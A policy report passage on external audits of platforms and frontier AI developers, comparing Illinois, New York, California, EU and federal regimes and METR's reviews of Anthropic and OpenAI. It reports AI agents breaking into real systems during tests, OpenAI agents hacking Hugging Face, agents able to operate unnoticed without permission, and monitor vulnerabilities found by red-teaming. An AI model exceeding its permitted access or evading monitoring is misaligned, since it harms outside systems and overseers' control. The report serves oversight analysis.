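An audit that starts from the company's own risk assessment may also miss risks the company left out. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot built into X, to make sexual images of real people, including at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) examined three annual risk reports from X and found that none had treated Grok as a possible risk. One described the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. An auditor who checked only whether X had followed its procedure could have found the paperwork complete.

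Outside tests can uncover problems that remain after an audit. In June 2026, after two rounds of audits, a German consumer organisation tested the public advertising archives of seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and TikTok. None of the archives fully met the law's requirements, and the search function was limited or unusable in all seven (etailment's *DSA-Werbearchive* (2026)). The auditors may have already reported these faults, in which case the companies had not fully corrected them.

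The clearest changes have followed action by the Commission. More than a year after the Commission published preliminary findings against it, Meta agreed to let users report illegal content in no more than two clicks, instead of 11 to 20. Meta has four months to make the change and risks a fine if it does not (Punto Informatico's *DSA*). The audits may have helped the Commission find problems or build its cases, but the public record does not show how much.

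The Commission is also using an audit at Temu, a Chinese shopping platform that it fined €200 million in May 2026 for failing to properly assess the risks from illegal products. In October it accepted Temu's plan to correct some of its violations, on condition that an independent auditor check the work, as Fakti's *EC* reports. The Commission will then decide for itself whether the measures reduce the risk to consumers. Temu still bears the consequences if the auditor is too lenient and the Commission notices.

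The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, and its extra duties under these rules begin in January 2027 (National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act*). OpenAI will then have to hire an auditor to check ChatGPT's compliance with the same vague duties on risk that the first auditors mostly judged by paperwork.

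## What laws and pledges require of audits of AI developers

No American law yet requires an outside auditor to check how a frontier developer controls its most dangerous models. Illinois will be the first state to require this, from 2028. Legislators in New York and in Congress have proposed similar rules, and California is setting up a voluntary scheme. Six companies have told the White House that they will hire auditors by the end of December 2026. In the European Union, by contrast, the Commission can examine the models itself.

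### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits it requires start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). They will apply to companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

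The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which the sponsor filed about seven weeks before Pritzker signed the bill, sets out the audit in detail. Each developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks. These are foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies and how it protects the model from theft.

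The auditor checks whether the developer has met these requirements. The law does not specify how much risk is acceptable or which safeguards are good enough, so the audit mainly tests whether the developer has followed its own rules. If a company promises to withhold any dangerous model until two named safeguards are working, an auditor can catch it breaking that promise. A company that promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards" has committed to almost nothing, so the auditor has little to check. The law therefore gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, although customers and journalists can read them and may notice the vagueness.

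Under the Illinois amendment, the developer chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But a developer that dislikes one year's report can hire someone else the next year, as in Gujarat's usual system. The amendment also lacks Gujarat's certification and rotation rules for auditors. It requires auditors to have relevant expertise and follow generally accepted auditing standards, but nobody repeats their tests.

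The auditor can see all "materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The amendment does not expressly entitle the auditor to test a model or interview staff. Like Facebook's privacy assessors, an auditor who only reads documents could miss procedures that do not work.

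### What follows a bad report in Illinois

The auditor's report must describe any material failure to comply and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. The developer does not have to follow the recommendations.

The developer can still be penalized for what the auditor found, because failing to follow its own framework breaks the law. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

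However, the attorney general may not see everything the auditor saw. Developers decide for themselves what to redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the law gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted report. The attorney general could probably obtain it in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue, and the evidence for those may be in the redacted material.

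The fines are also small for companies of this size. The maximum of a million dollars is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest developer the law covers. If a promised safeguard would cost $20 million, a developer that left it out would save $19 million even if the attorney general were certain to discover its absence and win a single maximum fine.

Expected penalty for a first violation = 1.0 × $1 million = $1 million

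Under the deterrence formula, the developer would save $19 million by leaving the safeguard out. Several violations would cost more, but the amendment does not explain how to count them. The developer could also avoid the violation by deleting the promise from its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Other pressures may matter more than the fine. The law firm Cooley warns its clients that an audit report could become a "roadmap" for regulators and evidence in later lawsuits. The Illinois law does not let members of the public sue over violations, but someone injured by a model could still use a published finding in an ordinary negligence case. Cooley also advises developers to review the role of legal privilege in audits, since privilege can keep some communications with lawyers out of court. That advice is sensible, but if developers take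 it too far, audit reports will cover less of what goes wrong.

### New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like the Illinois law, it requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents, and it sets the same maximum penalties. It does not require audits.

The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), a bill that Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in May, would add a yearly check by a "third party verifier". This verifier, too, would test the developer against its own framework, but the bill fixes several of the weaknesses in the Illinois law:

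- The verifier would report where the framework needs more clarity or detail, which makes it harder for a developer to hide behind vague promises.
- The verifier would check whether the developer's redactions were justified, and the attorney general and the state office that administers the RAISE Act could read the full report on request.
- The verifier would compare the developer's public statements about risk with what the audit found.
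- The verifier, rather than the developer, would publish the summary, within 60 days of finishing the report.

Developers would choose their own verifiers, but from 2029 only from those the state had accredited. The state could revoke an accreditation and stop a verifier's employees from moving straight to a developer. This would give verifiers something to lose by being lenient, much as American accounting firms risk sanctions from the board that inspects them. The state would also have to set a minimum level of access by July 2028.

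A developer that failed to hire a verifier or provide access could face the same fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in Illinois, the developer would not have to fix the problems the verifier found, though it could be fined for breaking its own framework. If the Legislature does not pass the bill before its two-year session ends in December, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

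### California

California passed the first of the three state laws, SB 53, in 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish safety frameworks and say how they use outside assessors, but they do not have to use any. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

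*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the idea behind SB 53. Developers know most about their own models, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The law is much more specific about what developers must disclose than about who will check it.

In September 2026 California added two laws that could supply auditors. SB 813 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813*, an analysis of an earlier draft of that bill, defines one kind of audit that tests whether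 a system complies with state law and another that assesses it against an "advanced safety standard". The second kind could test more than whether a developer keeps its own promises, which the Illinois audit mostly cannot do.

But no developer has to hire an IVO, and the Legislature removed the strongest reason to do so. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), under an early version of the bill, if a model was certified when it injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the person harmed proved otherwise. That presumption does not appear in the summary of the final law.

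That change could help or harm the quality of audits. Protection from lawsuits might have persuaded most large developers to undergo one, but it would also have given them a strong reason to seek the IVO most likely to approve them. The early version tried to limit this by letting the attorney general choose which bodies could issue certificates and by requiring those bodies to withdraw certificates from unsafe models. Removing the presumption reduces what a developer gains from choosing a lenient IVO, and from hiring one at all.

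The scheme is not yet running. SB 813 gave the agency until January 2028 to set it up, but Governor Gavin Newsom brought the deadline forward in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September. The agency must now publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026), complete key work on the auditor register by 1 December 2027. Each IVO must report to the agency and the Legislature every year, starting at least 12 months after its designation, so the first report is unlikely before the middle of 2028.

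The same order asked officials and outside experts whether California should go further. It raised four possibilities:

- placing IVOs inside developers' laboratories to carry out periodic audits
- requiring independent checks of the frameworks and risk assessments that developers already file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an IVO would test regularly
- widening the list of incidents that developers must report

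The last matters because a law's definition of an incident can be narrow. Under the Illinois amendment, for example, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury or falls under another heading, such as the model deceiving the developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. If a model broke into another company's computers during a test without hurting anyone, that might not count. The order asks specifically about covering the incidents of this kind that developers disclosed in 2026.

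Recommendations issued on 18 November would have California set baseline safety standards itself instead of leaving them to companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Developers would need independent testing while they train, develop and deploy their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

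If California adopted all of these recommendations, its auditors would have an outside standard to test against and a regulator with much stronger powers than a $1 million fine. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the Legislature and his successor will decide what to do with them.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. The strictest duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses such a risk. Makers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, although makers have until August 2027 to bring models already on sale before August 2025 into compliance.

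The Commission can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious problem, it can require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, 3% would be $600 million, 200 times the maximum Illinois fine for a repeated violation.

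The AI Act does not require a yearly audit by a private firm. The provisions for outside evaluators are mainly in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025 that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies.

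Signatories of the Code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test each model that poses a systemic risk, and to give them enough access, information and time. A developer can skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer looked early for a suitable evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and could not find one. A developer that could not find an evaluator must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

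The second exception is reasonable while few organisations can do this work, but a developer's search for an evaluator could fail because it offered poor terms. Signatories must send the Commission their outside evaluators' reports or explain why there are none, so the Commission can see when this happens.

These tests also differ from the Illinois audit because they examine the model and its safeguards. An Illinois auditor could find that a developer had followed its testing procedure perfectly even though its model was dangerous. A European evaluator could detect that danger but might not learn whether the developer had kept its other promises.

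The Commission said that during the first year it would work with signatories acting in good faith instead of treating every shortfall as a breach. If it continues this way now that it can issue fines, its approach will be close to consultative supervision. Silicon Valley Bank's failure showed that enforcement powers achieve little if supervisors take too long to use them.

### The White House accord

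In the White House accord of September 2026, the companies promised to strengthen their internal controls, hire an external auditor by the end of December and give a board committee responsibility for safety. President Trump said that he would appoint someone to oversee the arrangement. The accord has no legal force, so a company would not break any law by missing the deadline or ignoring its auditor.

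A developer that breaks a public pledge might still violate a law against deception. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers, including by breaking their public promises. If a developer falsely advertised that outsiders audited its models every year, the FTC could argue that it had deceived customers who relied on the claim. The agency made a similar argument about Facebook's privacy promises in 2011.

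The Facebook case also shows how slow this can be. For a first deception, the FTC usually obtains an order telling the company how to behave, and it can seek large fines only if the company breaks that order. Facebook paid its $5 billion fine eight years after the first settlement.

A vague promise would also be hard to enforce, because a company that promised only to hire an auditor could hire a lenient one and ignore the report. The FTC would have a stronger case if the company had also said publicly that it would correct the problems the auditor found. The FTC's leaders would also have to be willing to act against companies that had made the promise at the president's request. State attorneys general have similar powers over deception and may be more willing to use them. The Illinois law is more direct because it forbids a large developer to make materially false or misleading statements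 about whether it follows its framework.

### The federal audit bill

The FRONTIER Act, a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would create a federal system of audits. They introduced it on 23 July, and the House sent it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September a senior OpenAI executive endorsed the bill's plan for outside reviews of AI companies' technology, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

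Under the July version, the federal government would license and oversee IVOs, and the largest developers would each have to retain one for continuous assessment. Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards "achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". This test is much more demanding than the one in Illinois, because a developer could follow a weak framework exactly and still fail. How strict the test was in practice would depend largely on who defined "acceptable".

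The bill's provisions on transparency and incident reports also set a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. A 30-day violation could cost up to $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

However, the audits would apply to fewer companies. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* puts the thresholds for a "very large" developer at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending on AI over the previous 36 months. A developer with $1 billion in yearly revenue would need an audit in Illinois but might not need an IVO under the federal bill.

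The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers, following the November elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trahan has already published an outline of a new version but not its full text.

### Attempts to override state law

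The most contested part of the bill is how far it would override state law. The July version would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, which could have ended the Illinois audits before they began. Trahan's outline of 19 November would instead make the federal rules a minimum and allow more protective state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

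It may be hard to say which law is more protective. Illinois would audit more companies, but the federal IVOs would apply a tougher test. A court could reasonably decide either way, or keep the Illinois rule only for developers that the federal audits do not cover. Under the amendment, Illinois's emergency agency can also let developers comply with a federal law instead, if that law requires audits and incident reports that are at least substantially equivalent.

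So far, Congress has not overridden state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some broadband funding.

In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal rules would displace state laws such as Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, objected that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to override state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Neither the order nor the proposed statement repeals any law, and any legal effect would depend on the courts or Congress.

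Federal pressure may affect state laws even without a court ruling. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's law, and the state replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled. In Utah, a Republican bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It died in the state senate after the White House wrote to oppose it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Legislators in other states will have noticed, though neither case proves that federal pressure was decisive, since both measures also had local opponents.

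The technology industry's main argument for a single national law is that developers sell the same model everywhere and should not have to follow 50 sets of rules. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, objects to an earlier federal proposal to freeze state laws for three years, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). State audit rules still differ little in practice, because only Illinois requires audits and its law can defer to a federal one.

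### The regimes compared

The table covers only audits and outside evaluations, so it leaves out SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which require neither. New York's bill and the FRONTIER Act are proposals.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | New York S. 10373 (bill) | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | White House accord | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers that volunteer | Large frontier developers | Makers of models with systemic risk | Companies that signed | Developers above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending |
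| Who picks and pays | Developer | Developer | Developer; only accredited verifiers from 2029 | Developer picks under the Code; Commission picks its own experts | Company | Developer, from licensed IVOs |
| What is audited | Compliance with the law's framework rules and the developer's own framework | Safety and risk of AI systems | Compliance with own framework; redactions; public statements | Risks of the model; compliance with the Act | Model safety | Whether safeguards reduce risk to an acceptable level |
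| Access | Materials reasonably necessary | By agreement | Unredacted documents; state sets a minimum | Documents, model and source code for the Commission | No legal right | Includes unredacted material |
| Publication | Developer publishes summary and redacted report | IVO reports yearly to state | Verifier publishes summary | Evaluators' reports go to the Commission | No legal duty | Awaiting revised text |
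| Duty to correct findings | None, but breaking own framework is a violation | None | None, but breaking own framework is a violation | Commission can require changes | No legal duty | Awaiting revised text |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | None for declining an audit | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | None | $1 million per violation per day for reporting breaches |
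| Start | 1 January 2028 | IVO criteria due 1 May 2027; register due 1 December 2027 | 30 days after becoming law, or after the RAISE Act takes effect if later | Commission's enforcement powers began 2 August 2026 | Auditors due by end of December 2026 | Not law |
| Closest arrangement | Published report, with weak referral | Advice only | Inspection with referral | Inspection body that can punish | Advice only | Probably inspection with referral |

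Illinois is the hardest to classify. An Illinois auditor gives the report to the developer, which edits it before the state sees it, whereas a British lift engineer who finds a dangerous defect sends the report straight to the safety authority. Illinois's attorney general is a real backstop but depends partly on the audited company for information. New York's bill is closer to the British arrangement because the state could read the full report, although it would have to ask for it.

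California's IVOs and the accord's auditors count as advice because a developer can legally ignore them. A developer could turn that advice into inspection with a published report by releasing it in full. It could also agree in its contract with the auditor to fix any problems found, but the auditor would have to sue its own client to enforce that.

As of December 2026, only the European Commission can both examine a frontier model and impose serious consequences for what it finds. But the outside evaluators who test most models under the Code have no such powers. How much developers heed them will depend on whether developers expect the Commission to read the evaluators' reports and act on them.

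## What outside reviews of AI developers have changed so far

Since October 2025, METR has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's assessments of the risks from its own models. METR cannot order the company to change anything, so these reviews are an early record of how repeated inspection without enforcement powers affects a frontier developer. The record is small, but we can ask, as we would with a factory inspector's files, whether the firm had corrected each fault the inspector found by the next visit.

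METR takes no payment for its reviews, unlike the private auditors in Gujarat, who depended on the plants for their fees. Companies do give METR free use of their models. Anthropic has no fee to withdraw, but it could decline the next review.

### Sabotage and misalignment

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe and sets out the evidence. METR checks whether the evidence supports the argument.

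The first of these checks was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered the models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic had argued that these models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. METR read both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so it knew what Anthropic was keeping from the public. METR broadly agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but acknowledged that its own methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

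In early 2026 METR reviewed two versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6: the version of 11 February and a revised one that Anthropic gave it on 3 March. METR (2026) wrote that it expected Anthropic to update the public version to match. Anthropic may have made some of the changes because of METR's comments, but the dates alone do not show this. Revising a risk report does not make a model safer, though it may give the public a more accurate picture of the danger.

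At about the same time, METR's David Rein worked inside Anthropic and tested the systems that monitor its AI agents. According to METR's summary of the exercise (2026), he found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic soon patched some of them. None severely undermined the main claims in the Opus 4.6 report. Anthropic received a 26-page account, and some of METR's own staff received a redacted one. This secrecy is reasonable because a list of weaknesses would help attackers. But outsiders do not know how many vulnerabilities Rein found or how many remain, so they cannot calculate what share Anthropic fixed, let alone what share stayed fixed.

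Anthropic published a 186-page risk report in August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal website, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the misalignment section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

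Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments but did not alter any conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

It is hard to tell from these reviews whether the problems they identified were fixed. Each review covered different models, and by August 2026 the sabotage question had become one part of a much longer report. A criticism of Anthropic's argument about Opus 4 may not apply to a later model.

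### The speed of AI research

METR's two reviews of the same subject, automated research and development (R&D), are a better test. The worry is that AI will do so much of the work of building new AI that its capabilities grow faster than anyone can manage the risks.

METR's first review of this subject, in May 2026, was much harsher than its reviews on sabotage. It concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey of how staff used the company's models. Only 16 people took part, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes, and earlier METR research had shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. For example, an AI that cannot run a project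 alone might still let each researcher test twice as many ideas.

By August, Anthropic had partly dealt with the second criticism. It had changed its threshold for automated R&D, as its *Risk Report* (2026) shows, and it discussed how much AI was already accelerating its research. It may have done so because of METR's review or because the acceleration had become too large to ignore. There is less sign of improvement on surveys. When METR returned in the autumn, some of the evidence on productivity came from informal polls on Slack.

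The August report also created a new problem, because what Anthropic said in public differed from the private version. In public, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

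In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A difference as small as that between 1.97 and 2 can decide whether a company has crossed a threshold. METR also judged that the public report understated the acceleration. It could compare the public report with the non-public version only because Anthropic had shown it both.

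### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The same day, METR published its most detailed review so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The reviewers interviewed about 15 staff and saw test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and headcount, and Anthropic's own analyses. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

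METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests of AI into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the method.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
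| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the company's recent improvement. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make Anthropic's progress look smaller by comparison.

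METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress doubled and the causes simply add up, that works out as follows:

Extra speed due to AI = 0.80 × (2.0 − 1.0) = 0.8

Speed without AI's contribution = 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2 times the earlier rate

This is a rough illustration of a very uncertain guess. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025.

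Staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. If that were true, we might expect much more than a doubling. People may exaggerate, or they may do some tasks 12 times as fast but wait as long as before for experiments to finish. METR found these reports hard to interpret.

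METR's conclusions apply only to "well-specified tasks", where success is clearly defined. AI might be improving more slowly at choosing which research to do. METR found no convincing sign of a bottleneck that would slow progress within a year, but it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as new information arrived. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's staff also disagreed among themselves.

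Access to unreleased models changed the estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's earlier published estimate was about 1.7, and that adding the newest internal models raised it to 1.9. He also argues that someone who looked only at public models could make a case that the rate of progress had barely changed, apart from one sudden jump.

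### The redactions and Anthropic's reply

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic let METR publish the main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The public knows roughly how much is missing, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions.

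Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, replied the same day. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his full statement. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the danger METR was worried about.

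This is a good reason to hide the methods that produced the speed-up, but a weaker reason to hide its size. METR said the redactions also limited how precisely it could describe the acceleration. Detailed figures might show competitors which kinds of research were working, but competitors would learn little from a more precise overall number. Outsiders cannot judge whether Anthropic redacted the right material without seeing it. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress ask for the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

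McCandlish also promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed-up, state where it stood against its safety framework and announce new safety and security measures. That commits the company to answering METR's most important point, about the threshold. In his reply, he did not correct the August report or say that Anthropic would slow down, and METR could not require either.

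### A fault found while preparing for the visit

The clearest benefit of a METR review so far came before the review began. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and found three incidents in which the models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. This happened because a partner had mistakenly connected the test environment to the internet.

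In August, Anthropic staff collecting transcripts to share with METR noticed a set that the company's earlier search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. This review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

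This fits the theory that inspections work partly by making managers pay attention. METR had not told Anthropic about the fourth incident, and Anthropic faced no fine for failing to find it. But Anthropic had already disclosed three similar incidents, so it had a strong reason to avoid the embarrassment of METR discovering another. Anthropic might have found the missing transcripts eventually anyway.

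### Four companies and a right to withdraw

METR has also tried to inspect several developers together. Its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start operating without permission and go unnoticed. It concluded that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to do this on a small scale.

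METR also wrote private reports for the companies, and a company could withdraw without the public learning that it had taken part. These terms probably made it easier for companies to agree. A private report can describe a weakness in enough detail for the company to fix it, and the option to withdraw privately makes joining less risky for a company that is unsure what METR will find.

The right to withdraw could also make the published results misleading. Suppose ten companies join a review, METR finds serious problems at five, and three of those five withdraw. The published report would cover seven companies, with serious problems at two of them, or 29% instead of 50%. In May 2026 METR reported the same basic problem at all four companies, so the worst performers do not appear to have withdrawn from that review. But if a future report showed better results, readers could not tell whether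 any company had withdrawn.

### Who decides what evaluators can publish

Anthropic changed its terms for admitting outsiders during the autumn of 2026, and on 15 October it announced a three-tier system. The table compares those tiers with the terms of METR's two earlier reviews, and draws on CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

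| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of misalignment | Internal risk report | Anthropic could veto it or redact any part |
| METR's November assessment | Internal data and interviews | Anthropic could redact anything not already public; METR could disclose this |
| Lowest tier, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio | Enough for a narrow review | Needs Anthropic's permission |
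| Middle tier | More information | Does not need permission |
| Highest tier, so far only METR | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Does not need permission; Anthropic can redact only certain categories |

The highest tier's categories include customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how models are built. METR can describe in general terms what Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with METR's six embedded researchers as they would with colleagues.

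The November assessment began before this system and did not use its terms, so its heavy redactions do not show that Anthropic has broken its new promise. METR could test that promise by repeating the assessment under the new terms. Anthropic could still hide details of how its models are built, but it would have less scope to hide evidence simply because it might help a competitor. How much less would depend largely on how broadly Anthropic interprets the permitted categories.

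Reviews in the lower tiers also matter, because a group such as SecureBio may know far more than METR about biological weapons. But Anthropic can stop such a group from publishing a critical review. If Anthropic released only favourable reviews, readers would get too positive an impression, even if each review were honest.

### OpenAI's assessors and its own staff

OpenAI also promised in September to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, and in November it announced four assessors. Having several could make it harder for a company to rely on one friendly reviewer. But being free to publish without permission would protect the public more than having four assessors instead of one.

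It would also help if the assessors could return to check what OpenAI had fixed. After the summer review of its monitoring system, METR and Redwood Research had to rely on OpenAI's own account of the repairs. METR also investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Assessors can learn what went wrong from such an investigation, but they would need to return later to establish whether the company has prevented a repeat.

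Evaluators also depend on employees willing to tell them where to look. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, which drew attention because the dismissals involved staff who had dealt with outside evaluators. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, counts the dismissals among the signs of a poor safety culture, though he says OpenAI felt forced to make them.

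If the researchers were dismissed for breaking reasonable rules on confidential information, OpenAI could fairly say that staff must follow those rules even when evaluators have access. If OpenAI dismissed them for being candid with evaluators, other staff would learn to say less, and even an assessor with a company laptop would miss problems. Staff who do not know which explanation is true may be cautious either way. A developer could reduce this problem by stating in writing what employees may tell an evaluator and promising not to punish them for it.

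David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned the same week. He argued that the companies were not nearly careful enough, and that new rules would not be sufficient without a change of culture. His view is especially relevant to voluntary reviews, because a company faces no penalty for ignoring a finding and will fix the problem only if its managers think it important.

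### Government testers without powers

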